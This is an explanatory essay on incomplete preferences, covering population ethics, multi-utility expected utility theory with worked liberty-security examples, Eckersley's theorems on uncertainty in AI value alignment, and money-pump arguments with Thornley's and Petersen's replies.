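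Suppose one person's wellbeing falls from 20 to 19 and somebody is added at 2. If we subtract 0 from each person's wellbeing, the total rises from 20 to 21, but if we subtract 4, it falls from 16 to 13. The two populations are therefore incomparable, even though lowering the first person's wellbeing was bad and adding the second person was neutral. We can repeat these changes until the first person is in misery, and the result will still not be worse than the original, provided that enough people at 2 have been added. Broome calls this neutrality greedy, because neutral additions can keep a harm from making the result worse.

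The same method gives a general rule. The larger of two populations is better if its total wellbeing is higher by at least 4 for each extra person, and worse if its total is no higher. Between these limits, the two are incomparable. The table uses this rule to compare other futures with one in which 8 billion people each have a wellbeing of 10.

| People in the larger future | Better if average wellbeing is at least | Worse if average wellbeing is at most |
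|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 80 billion | 4.6 | 1.0 |

The gap between the limits grows with the difference in population, so this kind of incomparability matters most for the long-term future, but it also affects ordinary policies. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics warns in *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"* that greedy neutrality could prevent us from assessing environmental and social policies that change the population.

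Broome concluded that he had to give up the intuition of neutrality, while Rabinowicz defends it. Thornley suggests keeping a range of weights for happiness and suffering but dropping the neutral range. On this view, adding a happy life without suffering always makes a population better, so such lives can never cancel out the good in a population they join. Lives that mix happiness and suffering can still be incomparable with no life at all. This leaves fewer gaps in the ranking, but someone who is neutral about making happy people will not accept it.

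All these theories are about which population is better. People who care only about their own lives may have no preference between populations, or may be indifferent. But Russell's whole futures include everything a person cares about, and many people care how many others will live and how well.

### An argument that does not need gaps

Parfit also used incomparability to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. One argument for it starts with a population whose members have excellent lives, lowers everyone's wellbeing slightly, and makes up for the loss by adding many more people. If we can keep repeating this step, and each population is better than the last, we seem to end up with lives that are barely worth living. Parfit answered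 that some neighbouring populations in the series are only imprecisely equally good.

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, shows that the argument fails even if populations have a total ranking, because a sequence can keep falling without ever reaching a given level. For example, wellbeing might fall from 100 to 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, halving its distance from 50 each time but never reaching it.

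A total ranking can work like this if, for example, it scores each population by multiplying average wellbeing by n/(n + 10), where n is the number of people in billions. Ten billion people with an average wellbeing of 100 score 50. A population at 75 beats that score if it has more than 20 billion people. At 60 it needs more than 50 billion, and at 51 more than 500 billion. At 50 or below, no number of people is enough. For any population of people with good lives, adding people can make up for some small drop in wellbeing, but the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow.

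Parfit would reject this formula because it makes each additional life of suffering count for less, but Broome's point does not depend on it. The conclusion requires assuming that we can get all the way down in a finite number of steps, and that more people could make up for each one. Broome argues that intuition cannot reliably distinguish this assumption from the weaker one that Parfit stated. Thornley is reluctant to reject the stronger assumption. Broome shows that this argument gives no reason to deny that populations have a total ranking, though he does not claim that they do. The intuition of neutrality is better evidence that the ranking has gaps.

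### Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use one total ordering of outcomes. He cites impossibility theorems from population ethics, which prove that no total ordering can satisfy certain conditions at once, even though each condition seems hard to reject.

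One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with four populations. P has a million people at 100. Q has the same million people at 101 and an enormous number of others at 1. R has as many people as Q, all at 2, and S has the same number, all at 3.

| Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|
| Q is at least as good as P | Everyone in P gains, and the extra people have lives worth living |
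| R is at least as good as Q | R is equal, and most people are better off |
| S is better than R | Everyone is better off |
| P is at least as good as S | Very good lives are at least as good as any number of barely good ones |

The first three comparisons imply that S is better than P, but the fourth contradicts this. A machine with a total ordering must therefore get at least one of the four wrong. Eckersley argues that learning the ordering from human feedback would not help, because the conflict remains as long as the result is a total ordering.

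Rejecting one of the conditions can preserve a total ordering. For example, someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can say that S is better than P. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it, and he considers two alternatives.

One way out is a partial ordering, in which the machine may treat two outcomes as incomparable. Eckersley proves that to escape such a cycle without contradicting any condition, the machine must leave at least two of the comparisons open. If it left open only the one between P and Q, the other three would together imply that P is better than Q, which contradicts the first comparison. In Arrhenius's version, the machine gives up slightly less than it seems to, because his condition about P and Q requires only that Q is not worse, and leaving the pair incomparable fully satisfies that.

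The other option is to give the machine a probability for each of several total orderings. Every total ordering gets at least one comparison in the cycle wrong, so the comparisons' error probabilities must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of k comparisons, at least one must therefore have an error probability of 1/k or more, however the machine divides probability among the orderings. With four comparisons, at least one has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being wrong.

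Both theorems state the minimum uncertainty a machine must have to respect all the conditions. They do not show that the conditions are true, or what share of pairs of futures a person cannot rank. Of the two alternatives, only the partial ordering can represent a person who has no preference between P and Q but is not indifferent between them, because the probabilistic version, like Russell's assistance game, still consists of total orderings.

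### Comparisons that survive

Some comparisons hold on almost any of these views. If two futures contain the same people and everyone is better off in one, that future is better unless it is worse in some other way. Rabinowicz, Thornley and Arrhenius all use versions of this principle, which doesn't require weighing one person's gains against another's losses. Likewise, a future in which everyone has a very good life is better than one in which the same people live in agony.

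When the populations differ, fewer comparisons are safe. Parfit thinks nobody could defensibly deny that a world improves if everyone in it becomes slightly better off and many more people join them with lives almost as good. But someone whose neutral range includes such good lives would deny it. On Thornley's account of a neutral range, if we add enough neutral lives to a wonderful population, it is no longer better than an awful one. Most people would find that very hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that neutrality works this way.

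The remaining comparisons rule out many futures, but they help less with difficult choices. A government planning an electricity grid will quickly discard any plan that is dirtier, more expensive and less reliable than another. Each plan it keeps will have some advantage, such as lower cost or less pollution. Gaps in the ranking are therefore likely to be more common on the shortlist than among all the original options.

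## How does expected utility theory work without completeness?

Without completeness, expected utility theory uses a set of utility functions instead of one. It can still rule options out, but it often leaves more than one. An official with a shortlist of plans for an electricity grid, for example, still has to pick one, even if she prefers none of them to the others and can't be sure how any of them will turn out.

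### Lotteries, independence and continuity

Without completeness, the theory relies mainly on two other axioms, independence and continuity. Both concern mixtures of lotteries, such as a 10 per cent chance of lottery p and a 90 per cent chance of lottery r.

Independence requires that two lotteries compare the same way after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. In *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, Leonetti (2022) states that a person likes p at least as much as q if and only if they like a lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise at least as much as one that gives q with probability α and r otherwise, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.

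Suppose someone prefers future A+ to future A, which is the same except that it has slightly less liberty. Suppose also that there is a 90 per cent chance that a war will bring about some third future whatever they choose. They should still prefer a 10 per cent chance of A+ to a 10 per cent chance of A, because their choice makes no difference if the war comes. Likewise, if they cannot rank A against another future B, they cannot rank a 10 per cent chance of A against a 10 per cent chance of B.

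The axiom is plausible when a mixture is a chance of each option, but not when it is a blend of them. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, remark that few people's preferences over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it. With an even chance of A or B, the person will end up in one or the other, not in a compromise future with moderate liberty and moderate security.

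Continuity means, for example, that a patient who likes an operation at least as much as a drug at every success rate above 90 per cent must also like it at least as much at exactly 90 per cent. This rules out absolute priorities. Someone who gives liberty absolute priority would choose any chance of slightly more liberty, however small, over a large gain in security, and this violates continuity because they would choose the security if the chance were zero.

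### Aumann's one-way result

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) keeps independence and a weak form of continuity. Aumann accepted that the other axioms also describe people inaccurately, but he found only completeness hard to accept even as a standard for a rational person. Some choices are so hypothetical that nobody will ever face them, and a person may feel unable to answer honestly. Others are too complex to settle by intuition.

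Aumann gives the example of a person choosing between a cup of cocoa and a lottery over coffee and tea. They prefer the cocoa if the lottery gives a 75 per cent chance of coffee, and the lottery if it gives a 75 per cent chance of tea. Completeness and continuity together imply that they are indifferent at some exact probability in between. The person is willing to make the two rough judgments but not to specify the break-even probability any more precisely, and Aumann asks whether it is rational to force a decision.

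Aumann proved that, under his remaining axioms and with finitely many basic outcomes, there is a utility function that gives p a higher expected utility than q whenever a person prefers p to q, and an equal one whenever they are indifferent. Unlike in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, we cannot infer the person's preferences from these expected utilities, because two options that the person does not rank also have expected utilities, and one may be higher.

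With A, A+ and B, any function that gives A+ a higher number than A works. A could get 1 and A+ could get 2, while B could get any number, such as 1.5, 7 or −40. This doesn't conflict with the earlier argument that no utility function fits an incomplete ranking, because that argument required the numbers to match the preferences in both directions.

A function of this kind provides a completion, which is a total ranking that agrees with the incomplete one on every pair of options the incomplete one ranks. The person's ranking of the three options has five completions, because B can go above A+, level with A+, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A. Each completion keeps A+ above A and adds judgments that the person has not made. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes a large literature on when an incomplete preference has a completion with further properties, such as continuity.

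Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that anyone who maximises such a function will choose an option to which they prefer no alternative. If they did prefer an alternative, it would have a higher expected utility, and the chosen option would not maximise the function. The function therefore identifies one defensible choice, but it does not show which other choices are defensible, and nobody could work out from the numbers alone that the person had no preference between A+ and B.

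### A set of utility functions

To record the gaps as well, we need more than one function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested that incomplete preferences might call for utilities with several components, but they did not develop the idea. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the theorem that economists now use in 2004. As Leonetti states it, there is a set of utility functions that must all agree: the person likes p at least as much as q exactly when no function in the set gives q a higher expected utility than p. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. It has four consequences for any pair of lotteries:

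| Expected utilities across the set | The person |
|---|---|
| p is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one | prefers p |
| q is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one | prefers q |
| p and q are equal on every function | is indifferent |
| p is higher on one function and q is higher on another | has no preference and is not indifferent |

Unlike Aumann's result, this one runs in both directions. The set determines the preferences completely, including which pairs the person leaves unranked.

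The proof represents each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the various futures, with an arrow from q to p whenever the person likes p at least as much as q. Independence implies that only an arrow's direction matters, so a person who accepts a shift of probability from one future to another when starting from one lottery accepts the same shift from any other. Transitivity implies that the sum of two acceptable shifts is also acceptable. The acceptable directions therefore form a cone with no dents, and continuity guarantees that the cone includes its edges.

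Any cone like this can be carved from the whole space by flat cuts through its tip, each of which removes everything on one side. Each cut corresponds to a utility function, because expected utility rises on one side of the cut and falls on the other. If preferences are complete, then for every direction the person welcomes either it or its opposite, so the cone fills half the space and a single cut is enough. Three utility functions are always enough for three futures, but with four or more futures the cone can be round, and then no finite set of functions describes it exactly.

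Leonetti proves that the theorem holds for lotteries with finitely many possible results if the possible futures can be listed, even in an infinite list, and that it can fail otherwise. McCarthy and colleagues find the same limit by a different method. Whole futures may differ in quantities that vary smoothly, such as temperature or the length of a life, whose values can't all be listed. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok covered many of these cases by assuming a stronger form of continuity, which treats lotteries as close whenever their outcomes are close. Applying the theorem to all possible futures therefore requires that extra assumption.

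It also assumes transitivity, which critics of the small-improvement argument are sometimes willing to give up. Leonetti shows that independence alone yields a looser representation with several sets of functions. A person likes p at least as much as q if each set contains a function on which p does at least as well. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that models that drop both completeness and transitivity are coherent, but researchers have yet to test one against data.

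### A worked example

Suppose we can score each future on liberty and security. A scores 8 for liberty and 3 for security, B scores 3 and 8, and A+ scores 8.5 and 3. Each of the person's utility functions is a weighted average of the two scores. The person accepts every liberty weight w from 0.3 to 0.7 rather than one exact weight, and the weight on security is 1 − w.

A is then worth 8w + 3(1 − w), which simplifies to 3 + 5w. B is worth 8 − 5w, and A+ is worth 3 + 5.5w.

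| Weight on liberty | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.50 | 4.65 | 6.50 |
| 0.476 | 5.38 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 5.75 | 5.50 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.85 | 4.50 |

The three options fit the small-improvement pattern. A+ is worth more than A at every weight, so the person prefers A+ to A. A is worth more than B only when w is above 0.5, so A and B are incomparable. The improvement lowers the crossing point to 0.476, but B is still worth more than A+ at weights below that, so A+ and B are also incomparable.

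A large enough improvement makes A preferable to B. If we raise both of A's scores by the same amount, that amount must be more than 2 for A to be worth more than B at every weight, because A starts 2 points behind when w is 0.3. Raising only security, which A lacks, would take an increase of about 2.9. Raising only liberty would take about 6.7, which is impossible if the scores stop at 10.

As with Thornley's weights for happiness and suffering, this range of weights sets a range of exchange rates. A point of liberty is worth between 0.43 and 2.33 points of security. Choosing between A and B means trading five points of one for five of the other, and that one-to-one rate falls inside the range.

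### How far the set is unique

A single utility function is unique except that we can add a constant to it or multiply it by a positive number without changing any preference, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. With a set of utility functions, we can rescale each one separately in the same way. We can also add weighted averages of the functions to the set, or take them out again, without changing any preference, because if two functions both rate p at least as high as q, so does any weighted average of them.

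Leonetti's uniqueness result shows that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they become identical after we add every constant shift, rescaling, average and limit of their functions. This is because adding a function that we cannot build in these ways would cut some direction the person welcomes out of the cone, which would remove one of their preferences.

In the example, the two functions with weights 0.3 and 0.7 represent the same preferences as the whole range, since every weight in between is an average of those two. To check whether the person prefers one future to another, we only need to compare the futures at those two weights.

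This also means that counting functions is a mistake. A+ is worth more than B on 56 per cent of the weights from 0.3 to 0.7, but on only one of the two functions at the ends of that range, or 50 per cent. Both sets of functions represent the same preferences, so neither percentage is a fact about those preferences. The degrees of comparability that Hájek and Rabinowicz propose need an independent reason to count permissible rankings one way rather than another. So would any attempt to treat the set as a list of equally probable hypotheses.

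We also can't tell from the preferences what the utility functions represent. The same range of weights could represent vagueness in "better than", a variety of permissible preferences, or one person who has never settled how much liberty matters to them.

### What happens at the edge

If we raise both of A's scores by 2, to 10 and 5, the new future ties with B when w is 0.3 and is worth more at every higher weight. By the rule of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, the person prefers it to B. But a person who used only the function with weight 0.3 would find the two equal and might choose B. That function belongs to the set but does not provide a completion, because it loses the preference for the new future over B. Every weight strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 does provide a completion.

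Evren avoids this by counting p as preferred only when it is higher on every function. Every function then respects the person's preferences, so maximising any of them is safe. But under this rule the person no longer prefers the improved A to B, even though the improved A is better on almost every function and worse on none.

Each rule gives up a different kind of continuity. Under the first, the person prefers a future with scores of 10 and 5 to B, but loses that preference if security falls at all. Under Evren's, they prefer a future to B whenever both its scores are even slightly higher than 10 and 5, but not when they are exactly 10 and 5. David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that incomplete preferences cannot be continuous in both ways if any of them are strict.

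### Incomplete tastes and incomplete beliefs

So far the gaps in preference have come from what the person wants. Karni and Vierø (2020) give a medical example in *Comparative Incompleteness*. One treatment is expected to give a patient 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life, and another 15 years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but a patient who hasn't decided how much quality should count need not accept that calculation. Economists say such a patient has incomplete tastes, and represent those tastes with many utility functions.

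A person may instead know what they want but be unsure how likely each outcome is. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) illustrates both kinds of indecision with someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies, who may be unable to say how likely they are to fall ill or how much risk they are willing to bear. The economist Truman Bewley worked out the theory for unsure probabilities in 1986. His decision maker has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set.

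For example, suppose a city is deciding whether to install a network of cameras. For one resident, the future has a utility of 10 if the cameras deter robbery, 0 if they do not, and 4 if the city does not install them. The resident thinks the chance of deterrence is anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent. The expected utility of installing the cameras is then anywhere from 3 to 5, so the resident has no preference. If a trial in another city narrowed the chance to 45 to 50 per cent, the resident would prefer the cameras.

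Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni combined the two theories in 2013. In their version, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility on every pairing of a probability with a utility function. Suppose the resident has a second utility function, on which successful cameras are worth only 7 because of the loss of privacy. Even after the trial, the cameras' expected utility on this function is at most 3.5, which is less than 4, so the resident again has no preference, and more evidence about robbery cannot change that.

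Karni and Vierø show how to measure the two kinds of incompleteness separately. To measure beliefs, they compare a bet on an event with a lottery that has the same two prizes and a known chance of winning. The resident might prefer a bet on the cameras' success to any lottery with less than a 30 per cent chance, prefer any lottery with more than a 50 per cent chance to the bet, and be unable to rank the bet against lotteries in between. The resident's probabilities of success then range from 30 to 50 per cent. Tastes do not affect this range, because everyone prefers a higher chance of the better prize. To measure tastes, Karni and Vierø find the range of guaranteed payments that the person cannot rank against a lottery with known chances.

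Russell's definition concerns preferences between lotteries whose probabilities are part of the description, so it is incomplete tastes that threaten it. Incomplete beliefs may be a smaller problem for a machine that advises people, since it could estimate the chance of deterrence itself and leave only the values to the resident. (Experimenters have tried to measure which of the two is more common.)

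Some theories make preferences complete by weakening the condition for having one. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) compares Bewley's preferences with justifiable preferences. Under the latter, a person likes one option at least as much as another if at least one of their probabilities supports it. Justifiable preferences are complete because any probability supports one option or the other, but they need not be transitive, for much the same reason as Savage's "is not preferred to".

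### Options that nothing beats

The theory's main advice about choice is that a person should not choose an option if they prefer another that is available. If the options are A, A+ and B, this rules out A, because A+ is worth more at every weight, and leaves A+ and B. If A+ were not available, A would be acceptable too, because the person does not prefer B to it.

One could also require that an option be best on at least one utility function, which can be stricter than requiring that nothing beats it. Suppose the person can choose A, B or a compromise future, C, which scores 5 for both liberty and security and so is worth 5 at every weight. A is worth less than C when w is 0.3 and more when w is 0.7, while B is worth more than C at 0.3 and less at 0.7. So C is incomparable with both of them, and nothing beats it. But at every weight either A or B is worth at least 5.5, so C is never the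 best of the three.

The table shows what happens as the compromise improves.

| C's score for both liberty and security | Does another option beat it? | Is it best at some weight? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 or less | yes, both A and B do | no |
| More than 4.5 but less than 5.5 | no | no |
| At least 5.5 but less than 6.5 | no | yes |
| 6.5 or more | no, it beats A and B | yes, at every weight |

The two rules give different results only in the second row, and only if the person can't toss a coin to choose between A and B. An even chance of A or B has an expected utility of 5.5 at every weight, which beats the 5 from the compromise, C, so both rules rule out C when the coin toss is an option. Evren proves that, for the kind of preferences he studies, the two rules always give the same result when a person can choose any mixture of the available options. They can differ when mixtures are not available,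 as when a city must either build a road or not.

Some people will find it odd to prefer the coin toss to C without preferring either of its possible results to C. This cannot happen with complete preferences. Lederman regards it as a conflict between incompleteness and independence, and develops a theory without independence.

Aumann's corrections concern this relation between unbeaten options and best ones. Evren credits him with a result about sets of lotteries with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as all the mixtures of A, B and C. In these sets, every unbeaten lottery is best according to some utility function that respects the person's preferences. Aumann (1964) corrected the first version in a paper with the same main title, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which showed that Theorem B of the original was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many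 linear functions define the preferences, as two do in the example, or if we assume a stronger form of continuity. Theorem C needed a corresponding change.

The correction did not change the one-way result. Aumann published a one-page note 55 years later, *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2019), which the Econometric Society's *Online Comments* lists as correcting "a minor error".

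### Choosing among the unbeaten

When several options remain, the person needs another rule for choosing, and economists have studied quite a few. One is to keep what you have unless you prefer something else. Someone who lives in A would stay there when B became available, and someone who lives in B would stay in B, even if the two had identical preferences. Karni and Vierø find this inertia in a model of investors. The more incomplete an investor's preferences are, the further prices can move before the investor trades, and the harder it is to predict which portfolio they will hold.

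An option that nobody would choose can also influence the choice. Evren cites a model by Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella in which a person becomes more likely to choose A+ over B if A is also available, because A+ is clearly better than A and B is not. The model describes how people may resolve their indecision, but it gives no reason to think that A+ is better than B.

Other rules use the utility numbers directly. A cautious person might choose the option whose worst score is highest. Someone else might choose the option with the highest average score. Both rules need the numbers on different functions to be comparable, but the preferences don't make them comparable, because we can rescale each function separately without changing the preferences. The next table uses only the functions with weights 0.3 and 0.7, then doubles every number on the first function.

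| Scores at weights 0.3 and 0.7 | A | B | C | Best worst score | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 and 6.5 | 6.5 and 4.5 | 5 and 5 | C | A and B tie |
| First function doubled | 9 and 6.5 | 13 and 4.5 | 10 and 5 | A | B |

Both rows represent the same preferences, but the cautious rule picks C in the first row and A in the second, while the average gives a tie in the first and B in the second. In the first row, the cautious rule also picks the compromise that a coin toss would beat. Economists have the same problem when they add up different people's utilities, because people's preferences don't determine a common unit.

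One remedy is to value lotteries in money. For each utility function, we find the certain payment worth as much as the lottery, then judge the lottery by the lowest of these payments. Rescaling a function does not change its payment. Leonetti mentions that Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva derived a model of this kind, cautious expected utility, from the multi-utility theorem. The model gives a total ranking of lotteries over money. For whole futures, we would need another yardstick whose levels every function ranks in the same order, and the choice of yardstick could still affect the result.

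These rules also apply to one choice at a time. A person who has A+ may trade it for B, since they do not prefer A+ to B, and may later trade B for A, since they do not prefer B to A. They then have A, although they preferred A+ to A all along and could have kept A+.

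## Is it irrational to leave futures unranked?

Philosophers give the name "money pump" to a series of trades like the one from A+ to B and then to A, because in many examples the person ends up with what they started with, minus a payment to the trader. They use money pumps to argue that the preferences behind the trades are irrational.

The best-known money pump works on preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a story from 1955 in which a professor prefers contract C to A, B to C, and A to B. A dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the professor has the original contract and $60 less. Chang suggested the version for incomplete preferences in 1997. In both versions the person must know all the offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality.

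Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows that anyone who does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another they could have followed. Writers on AI safety have often assumed that such "coherence theorems" exist and prove that it is irrational to leave futures unranked. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention choosing a worse strategy. The complete class theorem does concern such choices, but it assumes that preferences are complete, so completeness needs a separate argument.

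### From a possible loss to a forced one

Chang's version does not force anyone to lose, because a person who swaps A+ for B can keep B, which they do not think is worse than A+. A trader who hoped to profit may only have given them B for A+.

Gustafsson accepts this, and argues first that the person should not have given up A+. Swapping A+ for B and then B for A is irrational as a sequence, so one of the swaps must be irrational. It cannot be the second swap, because A+ is no longer available by then and the person does not prefer B to A, so it must be the first. Whether the first swap was rational cannot depend on what the person does afterwards, so it was irrational even if they keep B. The general precautionary rule is that people should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave them with a slightly worse version of it and cannot leave them with anything they prefer.

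Gustafsson applies this rule even to someone who is certain they would keep B. This is hard to accept, because such a person is in effect choosing between A+ and B, and they prefer neither.

Anyone who follows the rule is safe from Chang's pump, but Gustafsson has another that exploits the rule itself. Suppose A− is A with slightly less liberty, and B− is B with slightly less security. The person has A+ and knows that a trader will make up to four offers. Accepting one ends the trading, and refusing all four leaves the person with A+. The person reasons backward from the last offer to decide what to do.

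| Offer | Future on offer | What a cautious person would do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | B− | Either accept or keep A+, since the two are incomparable |
| 3 | B | Accept, because refusing might lead to B− and cannot lead to anything they prefer to B |
| 2 | A− | Either accept or refuse and get B, since the two are incomparable |
| 1 | A | Accept, because refusing might lead to A− and cannot lead to anything they prefer to A |

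The person therefore swaps A+ for A immediately, although they could have kept A+ by refusing every offer. If small differences in money also don't affect their preferences, a trader can repeat the scheme until the loss is ruinous.

The argument relies on several principles, which Gustafsson lists.

| Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay for something you know you could keep for free |
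| Irrationality of single sourings | It is irrational to pass up an option and then choose a slightly worse version of it, if you knew what choices were coming |
| Rational decomposition | If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational |
| Future-choice independence | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person in fact does later |
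| Decision-tree separability | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on options that are no longer available |
| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | If two options stay incomparable when one gets slightly worse, they also stay incomparable when the other does |
| Preferential invulnerability | If some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are always irrational |

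It also assumes that the four offers are possible, that the person can reason backwards from the last one, and that incomparable options stay incomparable after some slight worsening. Because of the last principle in the table, it doesn't matter whether anyone ever meets such a trader.

Gustafsson's defences of transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they would fail if this argument failed. If the argument succeeds, it shows that people should have a total ranking, but not that they do have one, or which one they should have. All five completions of the person's ranking of A, A+ and B are safe from the pump, but they differ in where they place B.

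Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if you compared them, so he doesn't expect anyone to have ranked every pair already. Similarly, a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This answers the worry that nobody could hold a ranking of all possible futures in their head. But it doesn't resolve the case of the viewer of Russell's two films, who has compared two lives and still has no ranking.

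### A policy that blocks the loss

Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option if you prefer something you have already turned down. Someone who has given up A+ for B may keep B but may not then take A. The policy also blocks the series of four offers. A person who has refused B will not accept B−, so refusing B leads safely back to A+. A person who has refused A will not accept A−, so refusing A can lead only to A+ or B. Someone offered A therefore has no reason to accept it.

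Thornley is arguing about whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, but a person could follow the same policy. It would be a poor policy if it sometimes made people act against their preferences. Thornley proves that it never does, provided that the person's preferences are transitive and that they know what is coming and plan for it. Suppose you have turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. You prefer X to Y, so the policy rules out Y and leaves you with Z, even though you prefer Y to Z. By transitivity, you also prefer X to Z. Both options were therefore worse than X, so if you had looked ahead, you would not have turned X down.

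*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops this into a rule for choosing between whole plans. A person may follow any plan that is acceptable now, unless they preferred another such plan that was available earlier. Petersen proves that people who follow this rule never carry out a plan when they prefer another that was available, even if chance affects the results.

Petersen's rule prevents missed gains as well as losses. Suppose someone has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+. If they keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative, they will never swap A for B, so they will miss A+. Under the rule, they compare all three futures at the start and reject staying with A.

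### Should it matter what you turned down?

The policy makes choices depend on the past. Suppose two people with the same preferences live in B and can move to A. If one of them gave up A+ to live in B, the policy requires that person to stay, while the other, who has always lived in B, may move. A+ is out of reach for both of them, and Gustafsson objects that letting it influence the choice treats a sunk cost as a reason. He finds nothing irrational in abandoning a plan once the reason for adopting it is gone.

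The comparison with sunk costs is not exact. Someone who sits through a bad play because they paid for the ticket gives up an evening they would enjoy more, whereas staying in B means giving up nothing they prefer, because the policy applies only when their preferences leave the choice open. But Gustafsson's argument requires only that breaking the policy is not irrational, not that following it is a mistake.

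Another reply is that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices is. Gustafsson discusses such an example from Rabinowicz, and the scores for A, A+ and B illustrate the idea. Swapping A+ for B makes sense if liberty's weight is below 0.476, and swapping B for A makes sense if it is above 0.5. The person accepts weights in both ranges, but no single weight supports both swaps. Gustafsson answers that a fault in the sequence alone could never guide anyone, because people choose one step at a time.

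Thornley's policy gives guidance at each step, as long as people may take into account what they have turned down. Needing that condition is a drawback of this reply to the money pump, but it seems a smaller one than having to rank every pair of futures.

### Does the policy fill in the gaps?

A different worry is that people who avoid every loss end up behaving as if they had a total ranking. The AI researcher John Wentworth once argued that an agent with incomplete preferences isn't necessarily exploitable, using the example of one that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. He and David Lorell retract that claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which argues that incomplete preferences lead to strategies worse than an available alternative.

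A coin toss shows why gambles make the problem harder. Suppose a compromise future, C, scores 5.4 for both liberty and security, so it is incomparable with both A and B. If the coin lands heads, the person chooses between A and C, and if it lands tails, between B and C. Either choice is acceptable after the toss, but before it the person has four plans to compare.

| Plan | Value if liberty's weight is 0.3 | Value if liberty's weight is 0.7 | Weights at which it is best |
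|---|---|---|---|
| A on heads, B on tails | 5.50 | 5.50 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| A on heads, C on tails | 4.95 | 5.95 | 0.52 and above |
| C on heads, B on tails | 5.95 | 4.95 | 0.48 and below |
| C either way | 5.40 | 5.40 | None |

Choosing C whether the coin lands heads or tails is worse, whatever weight liberty gets, than choosing A on heads and B on tails. Thornley's policy does not prevent this, because someone who chooses C after the toss has not turned down anything better than C. Petersen's rule does, because it compares whole plans. But someone with one fixed weight could have chosen any of the three remaining plans. For example, a person who takes A on heads and C on tails acts just like someone who gives liberty a weight of 0.6.

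Petersen replies that a choice can be open even if the behaviour that follows it is predictable. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can tell which it will reach, but it could have picked either. Similarly, three plans were acceptable before the coin toss, while someone with a single weight would almost always have had just one. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the filling-in of gaps to the first step.

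The disagreement matters because Gustafsson thinks that preferences you must revise to avoid exploitation were irrational to begin with. Petersen's rule requires people to commit to a plan, but not to start preferring it to the others. Petersen also considers people who face choices they did not foresee. He proves that their behaviour fills no gaps in their preferences unless new options appear, and that when new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much their behaviour can fill in.

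### Two boxes and a dollar

Gambles cause trouble for incomplete preferences even when there is only one choice to make. In a puzzle from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010), a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box.

| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A and $1 | B |
| Tails | B and $1 | A |

If the dollar adds 0.1 to the value of either future at every weight, the left box has an expected value of 5.6 at every weight and the right box 5.5. By the multi-utility theorem, the person therefore prefers the left box. Hare's rule, known as prospectism, allows an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion of the person's preferences. The left box has the highest on every completion, so prospectism allows it.

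Comparing the boxes state by state does not favour the left box. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between B and a slightly improved A. If it landed tails, the choice is between A and a slightly improved B. The options in each pair are incomparable, so the person knows that they would not prefer the left box whatever they found inside. Some philosophers, known as deferentialists, conclude that taking the right box is acceptable, because people should defer to the preferences they would have if they knew the facts. Bales, Cohen and Handfield reject prospectism in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* because it conflicts with a dominance principle they call Competitiveness.

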